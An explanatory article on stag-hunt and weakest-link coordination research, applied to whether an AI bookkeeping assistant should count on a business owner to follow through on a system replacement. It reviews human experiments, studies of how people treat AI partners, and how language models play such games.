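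Silva's proposed measure compares the pull of the joint plan's payoff with the pull of the safe option's lower risk. It first rescales the payoffs so that joint success is worth 1 and being let down is worth 0. In the bookkeeping game, playing safe together is then worth 0.57, and a player who abandons the joint plan while the partner continues loses 0.36. The two pulls and their ratio are:

Joint plan: e^1 / (e^1 + e^0.57) = 0.61

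Safe option: e^0.57 / (e^0.57 + e^0.36) = 0.55

Ratio: 0.61 / 0.55 = about 1.09

A ratio above 1 favours the joint plan, so the bookkeeping game, at 1.09, slightly favours it. In data from ten experiments, with 2,528 individual choices, this ratio predicted behaviour better than the established measures did. But Silva also found that groups needed a larger advantage to settle on the joint plan than on the safe option. With a ratio so close to 1, it is not very surprising that groups settle on the joint plan in one setting and the safe option in another.

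An assistant can best use these measures as a starting estimate of what people will do. They don't change the 62% threshold. If a larger prize makes the owner more willing to take part, the assistant should include that in its estimate of how likely she is to follow through, and not count it again when it compares the two options.

### Why each extra person makes the plan more fragile

The replacement might also need the firm's accountant and a part-time clerk, either of whom could delay it. Economists study this situation with the weakest-link game, in which the lowest effort anyone in the group makes determines how much the joint project pays.

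In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 students choose an effort from 1 to 7. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Any effort level is an equilibrium if all players choose it, and the equilibrium at 7 is the best for everyone.

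*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that players' first choices varied widely and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% of the players had reached the lowest effort. When effort cost nothing, 84% chose the highest effort, 7, at once, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When the cost returned, effort in the same groups collapsed again, with 84% of players reaching the lowest level within five rounds. They plainly understood that 7 was the best outcome and had just seen one another choose it, but they no longer trusted everyone else to do so when effort had a cost.

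With the same payoffs, pairs did much better than larger groups when partners stayed together, and 90% of these players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the pairs changed every round, effort showed no clear trend. So a small group was not enough by itself, and keeping the same partner seems to have helped a great deal.

The arithmetic is easiest if players choose only between 7 and 1. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else does the same and 10 cents if anyone doesn't, while choosing 1 always pays 70 cents. A player should choose 7 only if the chance that *all* the others will is above 50%. A single partner therefore has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7, but in a group of 15, where the other 14 decide independently, each has to be more than 95% likely to. If each is 90% likely, the chance that all 14 choose 7 is only 23%.

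If the owner, the accountant and the clerk in the bookkeeping plan are each 85% likely to follow through, and their reasons for stopping are unrelated, the chance that all three will follow through is 61%. That is just below the 62% threshold, although any one of them alone would be reliable enough. The plan's chances are better than this if the same things tend to keep all three going, or if one can cover for another.

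Crawford argues that the larger the group, the less likely it is that everyone expects everyone else to find the highest effort obviously right. Crawford also shows that a population can recover from lapses in effort more easily when people play in pairs than when they all play together. In the example game, high effort pays 2 if everyone involved makes it and 0 otherwise, while low effort always pays 1. If a large population plays in random pairs, high effort remains the better choice as long as more than half make it, but if everyone plays in one group, a single person who switches to low effort makes high effort the worse choice for everyone else.

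Effort collapses mainly because the outcome depends on every single person. In related experiments, players in groups of nine were paid according to the group's *median* effort, which one person cannot pull down to the lowest level. Effort in these groups did not collapse, but settled at or near the starting median. Devetag and Ortmann point out that the median game also had harsher penalties for being far from the group, including possible losses, so the two experiments do not isolate the effect of the rule. Still, the result suggests letting the accountant classify a payment when the owner is away, so that the plan no longer depends on the least available person each week.

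### How much past behaviour carries over

The assistant may know how the owner behaved in earlier work and expect a good or bad start to carry over. Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, tested whether such a start carries over when the payoffs change. They put 140 students into groups of ten and paired them at random within the group each round. Each player got 20 if both cooperated and 10 if both defected, and a lone cooperator got nothing. Only the payoff for defecting against a cooperator varied. At 10 or 15 the game was a stag hunt, and at 25 or 30 it was a prisoner's dilemma. After each round, a die roll gave the current sequence a five in six chance of continuing. Each group played one game for about 30 rounds, then the other for about 30, and then the first again.

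When the payoff moved between 10 and 30, history made almost no difference. Whichever game came first, players cooperated about 99% of the time in the stag hunt and about 10% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Groups whose cooperation had fallen below 10% in the dilemma jumped to 90% in the first round of the stag hunt, where players predicted, on average, that 89% of the others would cooperate. Cooperation changed just as abruptly when groups moved from the stag hunt to the dilemma, and a long run of successful cooperation never carried over.

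The smaller change, between 15 and 25, produced two exceptions. One group cooperated 4% of the time in the dilemma and only 9% of the time in the stag hunt that followed. Another cooperated 24% of the time in an initial stag hunt and only 11% when it returned to the same game later. These groups faced a stag hunt with a break-even probability of 67%, compared with 50% in the version where everyone cooperated. Groups may recover from a bad history more easily when the joint plan requires less confidence, but with only two such exceptions, this is a guess.

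The bookkeeping assistant needs to know whether the earlier job gave the owner the same reasons to do her part. If she ignored a survey that mainly benefited a supplier, that is weak evidence about how she will treat a system she wants for herself. The assistant has much more reason to worry if she dropped an earlier replacement with similar costs and benefits. The groups that settled near their first median show that history matters a good deal when the game stays the same.

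Knowing that they will meet again can also change how people behave in their first encounter. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Clark and Sefton in which 60% of players chose the joint plan in the first round when they would keep the same partner, compared with 30% when partners would change. Players who kept the same partner had a reason to risk the joint plan early, since it could show their partner that they were willing to cooperate. An assistant and an owner who expect to work together for years are closer to these players than to those who changed partners.

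### Payoffs that keep changing

In most of these experiments people play the same game repeatedly, which almost never happens at work. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) changed the payoffs each round. The risky option paid 1 if both players chose it and 0 if only one did, while the safe option paid a random amount between 0 and 1 whatever the partner did. The safe payoff therefore equals the break-even probability, so a player offered a safe 0.7 needs to be 70% confident that the partner will also take the risk. They also shuffled the labels on the actions so that players could not just repeat the choice that had worked last time.

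Devetag and Ortmann report that players mostly chose the joint plan. When the safe option paid less than 0.5, 85% of choices in the first ten rounds were for the joint plan, as were nearly all in the last ten. When the safe option paid more than 0.5, which made it risk-dominant, the joint plan's share still rose from 65% to about 90%. The players seem to have learned a general rule, roughly "go for the better outcome", that worked in games they had never seen.

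This counts against the global-games argument, which predicts that slight private doubts about the payoffs will lead players to make the risk-dominant choice. A later experiment tested the prediction by showing some groups the exact payoff of the safe option and giving others only private, slightly inaccurate estimates. This made little difference, and play moved towards the better equilibrium in both versions, even where, according to the theory, private estimates should have ruled it out. It therefore seems doubtful that people actually follow the long chain of reasoning about one another's estimates.

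However, the original design was unusually favourable. In about half the rounds the joint plan was both better and risk-dominant, so players could build trust in easy cases before relying on it in harder ones. They also knew they would stay with the same seven people for 75 rounds and meet each about ten times. An owner who has completed several easy jobs with an assistant may be in a similar position, but a new owner facing one large replacement is not.

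### Who takes the risk

If cooperation in sessions of the same game can end near 0% or near 100%, it would help the assistant to know in advance which kind of person it is dealing with. Personal characteristics have mostly been poor predictors of who tries to cooperate in repeated games, but Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that people who choose the joint plan in a simple stag hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in games that repeat indefinitely. Their explanation is that some people are less troubled by strategic uncertainty and so are more willing to try cooperating.

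*Dynamic investment in teamwork skill* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025) found something similar in a task that builds up over time. More than 600 people played in pairs for several rounds. In each round, they first decided whether to pay for an improvement that would last until the end of the match, then chose between a team task and a safe individual task. The improvements paid off only if both players chose the team task. People who had been more willing to choose the joint plan in seven earlier stag hunts invested more. So did people better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, a common test of the ability to understand other minds.

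Overall, the pairs invested less than would have been best for them. Gill and colleagues point out that each player's investment also benefits the partner, which a self-interested player ignores. They also note that partners sometimes chose the individual task and left the investment unused. Both problems could affect the bookkeeping plan, since the owner's early work on old receipts is useful only if the assistant finishes the system.

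An assistant could therefore learn something from how an owner handles a small job that depends on someone else. But a tendency found across hundreds of people may be a poor guide to any one of them, and the assistant can't use any of these results directly as a probability in the formula. The results also concern willingness to join a risky plan, which is only the first part of follow-through.

### From a choice of minutes to a plan of months

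In all of these games, players do their part by choosing an action on a screen. A player who chooses the joint plan has already done what it requires, so there is no time to forget, fall ill or lose interest before the payoff arrives. Dal Bó and colleagues' sessions lasted less than an hour, and Duffy and Fehr's lasted about 90 minutes. In Gill and colleagues' game, investments carried over from round to round, but players still faced no gap of several weeks in which other work could get in the way.

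Devetag and Ortmann argue that coordination failure is probably the exception outside the laboratory, because the conditions that help in experiments are common there. People talk to each other, see what others are doing and meet repeatedly, and groups can start small and grow slowly. This is a good reason not to treat the collapse of the weakest-link groups as typical of teamwork. But these conditions mainly reduce doubt about what the other person intends. An owner can intend to send the receipts, know that the assistant is relying on her, and still not send them during a busy month.

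Devetag and Ortmann also admit that researchers in this field have paid little attention to whether their results apply elsewhere, and have rarely matched the payoffs to those of real situations. Most of the players were students who could not talk to one another and did not know who their partners were. They also played with other people, and people may behave differently with an AI agent.

Suppose a well-matched experiment showed that 90% of owners would choose the replacement. If each of them then had a 4% chance of giving up in any week, only 55% would both start and finish, and the assistant should repair the spreadsheets. To estimate how many will finish, the assistant needs to know how often people give up work they have begun, which a game that ends with the choice doesn't measure.

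## How people and AI models choose when paired with each other

The owner in the bookkeeping example would be relying on software. People are slightly less willing to risk a joint plan with an AI than with another person, but most still take the risk. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and most AI agents, often choose the joint plan too, but their choices depend heavily on the model and probably also on its instructions. There is less evidence about what models expect of people, and some of it suggests that they expect too much.

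### When ChatGPT decides for the partner

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 3,552 people. Five two-player games were played by 2,905 of them, and the other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. One game was a stag hunt in which each player got 8 if both chose the joint plan and 4 if both played safe. If only one chose the joint plan, that player got 1 and the partner got 5. The break-even probability of the partner choosing the joint plan was therefore 3/(3 + 3), or 50%.

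One player in each pair had AI support, so ChatGPT might make the decision for them. In some versions chance determined whether it did, and in others the supported player could choose to delegate the decision. The supported player kept the earnings either way, so anyone who failed to cooperate with ChatGPT also cost a real person money. In most versions the other player gave two answers, one to apply if a person made the decision and one if ChatGPT did.

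When a human made their partner's decision, 76% of players chose the joint plan, compared with 70% when ChatGPT made it. The differences were similar in the other games, with cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma falling from 56% to 49% and the share of players who would trust their partner with money falling from 74% to 62%.

ChatGPT chose the joint plan every time, so the 30% of players who played safe against it got 5 when they could have had 8. They could not have known this, because they received no feedback between games. Players were also wary of letting ChatGPT act for them. When their partner would know they had delegated, they handed over only 24% of their stag hunt decisions, the lowest share for any game. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that players did not want to risk ChatGPT failing to cooperate.

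The effect of this reluctance on payoffs depends on whose choices are matched. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), estimated that expected payoffs fell by 6% across the five games and by 7.4% in the stag hunt. It matched the choices people made towards ChatGPT with one another, as if two people had each treated the other as ChatGPT. The 2025 version matches people's choices with ChatGPT's own, and finds that average payoffs in the stag hunt rose.

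At the published rates, a person paired with ChatGPT would earn an average of roughly 7.1 (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5), while the person ChatGPT was playing for would earn roughly 5.9 (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1). Two people would each earn about 5.9 if both chose the joint plan 76% of the time, so ChatGPT's reliability would raise the partner's payoff considerably but barely change the payoff of the person it represented. Because ChatGPT always chose the joint plan, that person would also receive the worst payoff in 30% of cases.

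A difference of six percentage points is modest, but it could change the bookkeeping decision. Suppose experience with human bookkeepers suggested a 65% chance that the owner would follow through. If the chance were six points lower with an AI, it would be 59%, and the assistant should repair the spreadsheets. The comparison is rough because the experiment measured a single choice, not twelve weeks of work.

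The reluctance disappeared when players did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. On an index combining all the choices that affected payoffs, these players scored 0.71, while players in the comparison group scored 0.69 towards a known human and 0.65 towards ChatGPT. Yet the unsure players expected others to hand decisions to ChatGPT, and supported players did so 41% of the time. If people held back only because they thought ChatGPT was unreliable, the high chance of meeting it should have made the unsure players a little more cautious.

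People may react to an AI only when they are thinking about it. The design may also have exaggerated the difference, since players gave separate answers for a human and for ChatGPT and almost certainly noticed the contrast. The assistant cannot benefit from this uncertainty, though, because its owner knows it is an AI.

People who had used ChatGPT before were about as reluctant as those who had not. It also did not help to let supported players personalize ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. The drop was smaller among people who considered AI trustworthy and larger among those who found its decisions hard to predict. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an assistant might do well to show the owner exactly what it will do each week. Dvorak and colleagues caution that their results may not hold when people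 deal with an AI repeatedly and can correct their mistaken ideas about it.

### When other people might consult an AI

People may become more cautious even when every decision-maker is human. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) tested this in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* with a weakest-link game for groups of four. Each player divided 20 hours between a private project, which earned that player one coin per hour, and a joint project, which paid everyone 1.6 coins for each hour put in by the member who contributed the fewest hours. Each player earned 32 coins if all four put all their hours into the joint project, and 20 if nobody put in any.

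An extra hour on the joint project is worth giving only if the chance that all three partners give at least as much is above 1/1.6, or 62.5%, which is almost the same threshold as in the bookkeeping game. But if the partners decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be more than 85% likely to give that much.

The main comparison involved 161 people whom the researchers barred from using AI. They told 81 of them that the same ban applied to the whole group, and the other 80 that some members might be using AI. The first set gave 12.62 hours on average and the second 10.4, which is 17.6% less. (The paper's own figure of about 21% expresses the same gap as a share of the lower average.)

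Expectations fell by nearly as much as effort. People who thought others might be using AI expected them to give 9.41 hours on average, compared with 11.38 in the other set. They also thought a lower effort was appropriate. But they were just as willing to match other people's effort. Atella-Suri and Kube asked everyone how much they would give for each possible value of the lowest effort among their partners. In both sets, about 85% gave more when the others gave more.

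This pattern points to strategic uncertainty. The players were as ready as before to do their part if others did, but they had become less sure that others would. If the owner is hesitating for the same reason, the assistant could make her less hesitant by giving her good reason to expect that it will finish the new system, without having to change what she wants.

The result needs replication, partly because it contradicts the researchers' prediction. They expected effort to rise because they thought AI users would recognize the best equilibrium and aim for it. All participants had also just played a different game with the same group, in which each player gains by leaving the contributions to others. The possibility of AI use lowered contributions in that game too, and some of the pessimism from it may have carried over.

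Atella-Suri and Kube's result also appears to conflict with that of Dvorak and colleagues, who found no drop when people were unsure whether they faced an AI. Group size may explain part of the difference. With three partners, a fall in confidence in each from 88% to 82% would cross the 85% line. The rules may also matter. Atella-Suri and Kube's participants could not use AI themselves but thought others might, and they reported feeling less close to those group members, whereas Dvorak and colleagues' participants took turns in both roles.

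### Taking advantage of an AI

People might hold back even when they expect an AI to cooperate. Karpus and colleagues (2021) found that people expected cooperation from an AI but were more willing to exploit it than to exploit another person. Atella-Suri and Kube cite this work as evidence that people may cooperate less with artificial agents in social dilemmas, where a player can gain at the others' expense.

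A stag hunt offers no such gain, but the finding could still matter once the work is under way. With a human bookkeeper, she might keep sending receipts in a busy week partly to avoid wasting that person's time. She may worry less about this with software, and the assistant would then have to rely more on her own interest in the new system.

People can also become less cooperative when they learn that their partner is a machine. Atella-Suri and Kube describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), in which people cooperated more with bots than with human partners, but only until they learned that they were playing with a bot. Shen and colleagues (2025) instead gave some players an AI chatbot to help them decide. The players without one saw their assisted partners as more competitive and less warm, but overall cooperation did not change significantly.

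The evidence closest to ordinary work comes from Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), who added an automated member to teams that had to produce something together. According to Atella-Suri and Kube's summary, this could lower the team's performance and cause more coordination failures, and people trusted the team less and put in less effort. This happened even when the automated member was better at the job than the human workers. An assistant should therefore not assume that its skill at bookkeeping means the replacement will succeed. If the owner responds to a capable assistant by doing less, the project can still fail because receipts are missing.

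### What language models choose

An AI agent's choice depends partly on the language model it runs on. The table shows results from two-player stag hunts and the four-player weakest-link game. For the weakest-link game, the break-even figure is the chance that all three partners match the player's effort.

| Model | Source of the result | Break-even probability | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
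| ChatGPT (January 2023) | Dvorak and colleagues | 50% | Always chose the joint plan |
| GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, ERNIE 5.0 | Liu and colleagues | 50% | Earned the maximum of 4 per turn |
| GPT-5 mini | Liu and colleagues | 50% | Earned 3.64 per turn |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Liu and colleagues | 50% | Earned 3.56 per turn |
| Gemini 3 Fast | Atella-Suri and Kube | 62.5% | Advised full effort in 95 of 100 runs |
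| ChatGPT 5.3 Instant | Atella-Suri and Kube | 62.5% | Advised no effort in 81 of 100 runs |

The results in the middle rows come from *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), in which each model played with copies of itself. The payoff was 4 for joint success, 0 for a failed attempt, and always 2 for playing safe. The conditions favoured the joint plan. Players chose in turn and could see earlier choices, so the second player did not have to guess. The prompt included an instruction to help the group reach the "best equilibrium", which is a strong hint. In some of the two-player games, a single hunter was enough for success.

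Liu and colleagues then made some players unreliable by having the simulator secretly reverse their choices. Later players saw only the reversed choices, which also determined the payoffs. In games with five players, the joint plan succeeded only if at least three chose it. A model that had seen every earlier player choose the joint plan was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose it than one that had seen nobody do so. A simple rule that compares the share of earlier players choosing the joint plan with the break-even level predicted 83% of the models' choices, though only 62% of Llama's.

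Even so, the models relied on their partners too much. When the simulator reversed four of the five players, the remaining one earned an average of 1.44 per turn, although playing safe would have guaranteed 2. The games lasted at most four rounds, which left little time to learn. The instruction to seek the best equilibrium may also have kept the models relying on their partners. A developer who tells an assistant to aim for the most valuable outcome could likewise cause it to keep relying on an owner who has already stopped sending receipts.

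ChatGPT was much more cautious in a test by Atella-Suri and Kube, who described their weakest-link game to ChatGPT and Gemini as a participant would and asked what to do. ChatGPT usually advised giving nothing, which is defensible among strangers because people's efforts in this game varied widely. But when asked what to give for each possible level of effort by the others, it still recommended nothing at every level in 53% of runs. This is clearly a mistake, because a player whose partners all give 20 hours earns 32 coins by matching them and 20 by giving nothing. Gemini recommended matching the others in every run.

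The wording of the task probably explains part of the contrast between GPT-5.2's perfect score and ChatGPT 5.3 Instant's caution, since one prompt asked for help with a group goal and the other for personal advice. But the two experiments also differed in their models, group sizes and information about earlier choices, so they cannot isolate the effect of wording.

A larger study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models on 38 games, including two stag hunts with break-even probabilities of 67% and 75%. For these and four other coordination games combined, the models' coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%. A pair counts as coordinated even when both play safe, so these rates do not measure how often the models chose the joint plan.

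In ten other games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas and games about sharing costs or resources, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperating in those games usually means giving up some individual gain, so GPT-5 Nano might behave quite differently in a stag hunt. The speed at which these tendencies changed matters more for an assistant. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smaller models, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a few generations of Google's Flash models. A developer who has checked how readily an assistant relies on people would therefore need to check again after every change of model.

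### How models respond to a lapse

In a plan that lasts for weeks, the assistant also has to decide what to do when the owner misses a step. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem with GPT-4, which is now an old model. They paired it with a program that defected in the first round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

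Many newer models are also quick to retaliate. In Affonso's cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its partner cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 84% and 0.3%. Retaliation makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma because it discourages a partner from taking advantage.

Giving up after one failure would be a bad habit in the bookkeeping project. An owner who forgets the receipts one week has probably gained nothing by it, and may only have missed a step that she can still make good. If the assistant went straight back to the spreadsheets, it would turn her lapse into an abandoned project. The change in GPT-4's behaviour suggests telling the assistant in its instructions, as a simple precaution, that owners sometimes miss a week and carry on. But Akata and colleagues tested this in a different game, and an assistant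 that forgives every lapse could wait indefinitely for an owner who has given up.

Models can also overreact when there is no conflict of interest. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared people with several older models in a game where each player submits a number and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns whether the total was too high or too low and, in half the games, by how much.

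When the feedback gave the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it in the next round on average. Model groups corrected about 139%, so their totals tended to swing around the target. In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept the same number throughout a game, which left the others with less to adjust to. None of the model players did this. Groups of two or three people needed 4.3 rounds on average, while model groups of the same size needed 5 to 14. However, small groups of models beat people when the feedback gave only the direction of the error.

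The owner faces a similar difficulty if the assistant revises the plan whenever she is late. She can fit a weekly task into her routine more easily if it stays the same. Maini and colleagues got one model to change its answers less often through further training, so this tendency need not be permanent.

### What models expect of people

A model can predict its partner's choices correctly and still choose badly. Akata and colleagues found this in a game called Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. Matching on one option gives the first player 10 points and the second 7, matching on the other reverses these scores, and a mismatch gives both players nothing. People often solve the problem by taking turns. When GPT-4 played with a program that took turns, it kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched only half the time.

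The researchers' checks indicated that GPT-4 could predict the other player's moves even though it had trouble coordinating. It coordinated better when they asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, and the same method helped it coordinate with human players. An assistant could follow the same order by writing down how likely it thinks the owner is to follow through before it compares the replacement with the repair. This makes the assistant more likely to use the estimate, though the estimate may still be wrong.

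There is less evidence on how accurately models predict people's choices. Atella-Suri and Kube cite Capraro and colleagues (2025), who found that advanced models reproduce the general pattern of how people treat one another's interests but underestimate self-interest and overestimate altruism. An assistant with this bias would expect too much help from the owner and start too many replacements. The error should matter less in a stag hunt than in a game of pure generosity, because the owner also benefits from the new system. It would matter more in weeks when sending receipts is a nuisance and the benefit seems far away.

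Overestimating how rational people are could push the assistant in the same direction. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, argue that models of human partners should use prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. A typical estimate is that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. They explore the consequences only in simulations, without human participants, but the bookkeeping game shows why the assumption about rationality matters.

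Suppose the owner takes 60, the value of playing safe together, as her reference point. Joint success is then a gain of 30, and preparing for a system that the assistant never finishes is a loss of 40, which feels like 90. If p is now her confidence that the assistant will do its part, the two options are worth the following to her:

Joint plan: 30p − 90(1 − p) = 120p − 90

Safe option: 5p

The joint plan is better for her only if p, her confidence in the assistant, is above 90/115, or about 78%. If she maximized expected payoffs, she would need only 62%. If she is 70% confident, an assistant that assumes she maximizes expected payoffs will predict that she joins in, but she will play safe. This simplified calculation leaves out how people distort probabilities. Dal Bó and colleagues' results also suggest that attitudes to risk matter less than it implies, at least when the stakes are small.

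An assistant that assumes rationality may also overlook that an owner who wants to finish can be too busy for months to do so. Other errors can make a model too cautious about a joint plan. A model that reasons as ChatGPT 5.3 Instant did in the weakest-link game would choose the safe option even with a partner who was certain to cooperate. It would be a poor partner for the people in that experiment, most of whom were willing to give more when others did.

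The firm does worst when the assistant expects too much of the owner and the owner expects too little of the assistant. The assistant then starts the replacement while she holds back, and the firm gets 20, the payoff listed in the table for an abandoned system.

Overconfidence in people is easy to detect because a developer can count the failed replacements. An assistant that expects too little of people keeps repairing spreadsheets, so nobody learns how many owners would have finished a replacement. Even an agent that learns about its partner as it works gets little evidence of whether that partner follows through unless it sometimes leaves the partner something to finish.

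## Whether an agreement makes follow-through more likely

Before starting the replacement, the assistant can ask the owner whether she will send what it needs every week for twelve weeks. She will probably say yes. Nothing enforces that promise, but in most stag hunt experiments, people choose the joint plan far more often when they can make such a promise. How much her answer should raise the assistant's estimate depends on whether she could gain from an insincere promise and how long she has to keep it.

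### Aumann's objection

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Aumann argued that a promise to attempt a joint plan reveals nothing if even a player who intends to play safe gains when the partner believes the promise. In his example, a player who plays safe gets 8 if the partner attempts the plan and 7 if the partner also plays safe. If both attempt the plan, each gets 9, but a player who attempts it alone gets 0. Aumann concluded that an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

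The objection applies whenever T is greater than P. In the bookkeeping table, T is 65 and P is 60, so an owner who meant to play safe would gain only 5 by misleading the assistant.

But that 65 depends on the simplifying assumption that her payoffs are the same as the assistant's. More realistically, a replacement started on a false promise would be worth only 20 to her, while a repair would have been worth 60. An owner who knows she won't do her part therefore has good reason to admit it. The objection is stronger when somebody else bears the loss, for example when a manager promises to help with a project that another department pays for.

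The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still help players reach the better equilibrium, even where T exceeds P. They called a message self-committing if expecting to be believed gives the speaker a reason to do what the message says. A promise to do one's part in a stag hunt is self-committing. If the owner thinks the assistant believes her, she expects it to build the system, so keeping her promise gets her 90 rather than 65.

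Farrell had also suggested that timing matters. Aumann's argument is compelling when a speaker decides to play safe before choosing what to say, but it is less clear when the speaker promises first and decides afterwards, because by then the partner may be relying on the promise.

### Promises in laboratory stag hunts

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested a game that avoids Aumann's objection. Playing safe paid 800 whatever the partner did, so a player who planned to play safe had nothing to gain from a false promise. Trying for joint success paid 1,000 if the partner also tried and nothing otherwise, so it had a higher expected payoff than playing safe only if the partner was more than 80% likely to try. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs never achieved joint success without messages, but did so 53% of the time when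 one player could announce an intention and 90% of the time when both could.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports experiments at the University of Manchester with the same game and a second one in which T was 900 and P was 700. Each of the 160 participants played ten rounds of one game, with a new partner every round. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer, knowing they could still choose differently.

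Players promised the joint plan about equally often in the two games. When both players had promised it, they achieved joint success 137 of 148 times (93%) in the first game but only 32 of 130 times (25%) in the second. Given how others behaved in the second game, a player would have earned the most by promising the joint plan and then always playing safe, much as Aumann would have predicted. Messages also raised the share of mismatched outcomes in that game from 27% to 47%, because some players relied on promises that their partners broke.

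Players also needed more confidence in the second game, where the break-even probability was 88%, so the credibility of promises may not explain the whole difference. However, players behaved almost identically in the two games when they could not send messages, so the higher threshold alone seems unlikely to have produced such a large gap.

Charness got a very different result in an experiment with 252 people in Barcelona, using payoffs close to Aumann's. In the main version, one player in each pair marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose. Senders promised to follow the joint plan 95% of the time. After a promise, 94% of senders kept it and 94% of receivers relied on it.

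| Experiment | Who could promise | T compared with P | Break-even probability | Joint success without messages | Joint success with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | Both players | Equal | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | Both players | Equal | 80% | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, second game | Both players | Higher | 88% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, three games combined | One player | Higher | 67–88% | 16% | 86% |

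Charness then gave 24 people the same payoffs as in the second Manchester game, and they achieved joint success 84% of the time. His Barcelona players wrote on paper, and only one of each pair made a promise. They may also have expected more of one another. Charness does not firmly conclude which of these differences mattered. Aumann's objection describes a real risk, but that risk does not always materialise, and an assistant can't tell from the payoffs alone whether it will.

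Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing by making senders record their choice before writing the message. Of these senders, 82% said they had chosen the joint plan, but only 57% of those who said so had actually chosen it. Two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time and two almost never did. These results suggest asking the owner before she decides how much effort to give, while her answer can still affect that decision.

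A third game from Clark and colleagues is closer to the owner's realistic position. Playing safe paid 900 if the partner also played safe and 700 if the partner attempted the joint plan, so a player who meant to play safe wanted the partner to know it. Only about half the messages promised the joint plan, and pairs who both promised it achieved it 18 times out of 25. People seem quite willing to say they would rather play safe when they gain nothing by lying. The joint plan also offered a smaller gain here, only 100 more than playing safe together, and Clark and colleagues suspect that this put many players off. Still, the assistant should make it easy for the owner to say no, and it should take a hesitant answer seriously.

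### How repetition turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

The most direct evidence on agreements between people and a recent AI model comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026). In each round, each player earned 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so matches averaged five rounds.

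As in Skyrms's example, repetition changes the game. Suppose each player either defects in every round or uses grim trigger, the plan of cooperating until the partner defects and then never again. Since four rounds are expected after the first, the average totals for a match are:

| Player's plan | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 5 × 30 = 150 (R) | 0 + 4 × 17 = 68 (S) |
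| Always defect | 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 (T) | 5 × 17 = 85 (P) |

This is a stag hunt, in which grim trigger is the joint plan and constant defection is the safe option. The break-even probability is

(85 − 68) / ((150 − 105) + (85 − 68)) = 17/62, or about 27%.

Aumann's objection also applies here, because a player who plans to defect throughout gets 105 (T) rather than 85 (P) if the partner believes a promise and cooperates in the first round. But a player needs only 27% confidence in the partner, compared with 62% in the bookkeeping game. The table leaves out all other strategies, including tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move.

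### One conversation with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 participants play seven matches each. Of the participants, 180 played against GPT-5.2 and knew their partner was an AI. Of these, 54 could not communicate with it, 72 could chat with it for up to three minutes before each match, and 54 could chat with it before every round. The other 54 participants played one another and could also chat before every round. GPT-5.2 started each match with no memory of earlier ones.

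Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. One chat before the match raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. People who chatted were already cooperating more in the first round. GPT-5.2 started by cooperating in at least 89% of matches under all three conditions, so the conversation mainly changed what the people did. People who could chat with a human partner before every round cooperated 76% of the time. By the last three matches, the gap between cooperation with human and AI partners had narrowed to three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

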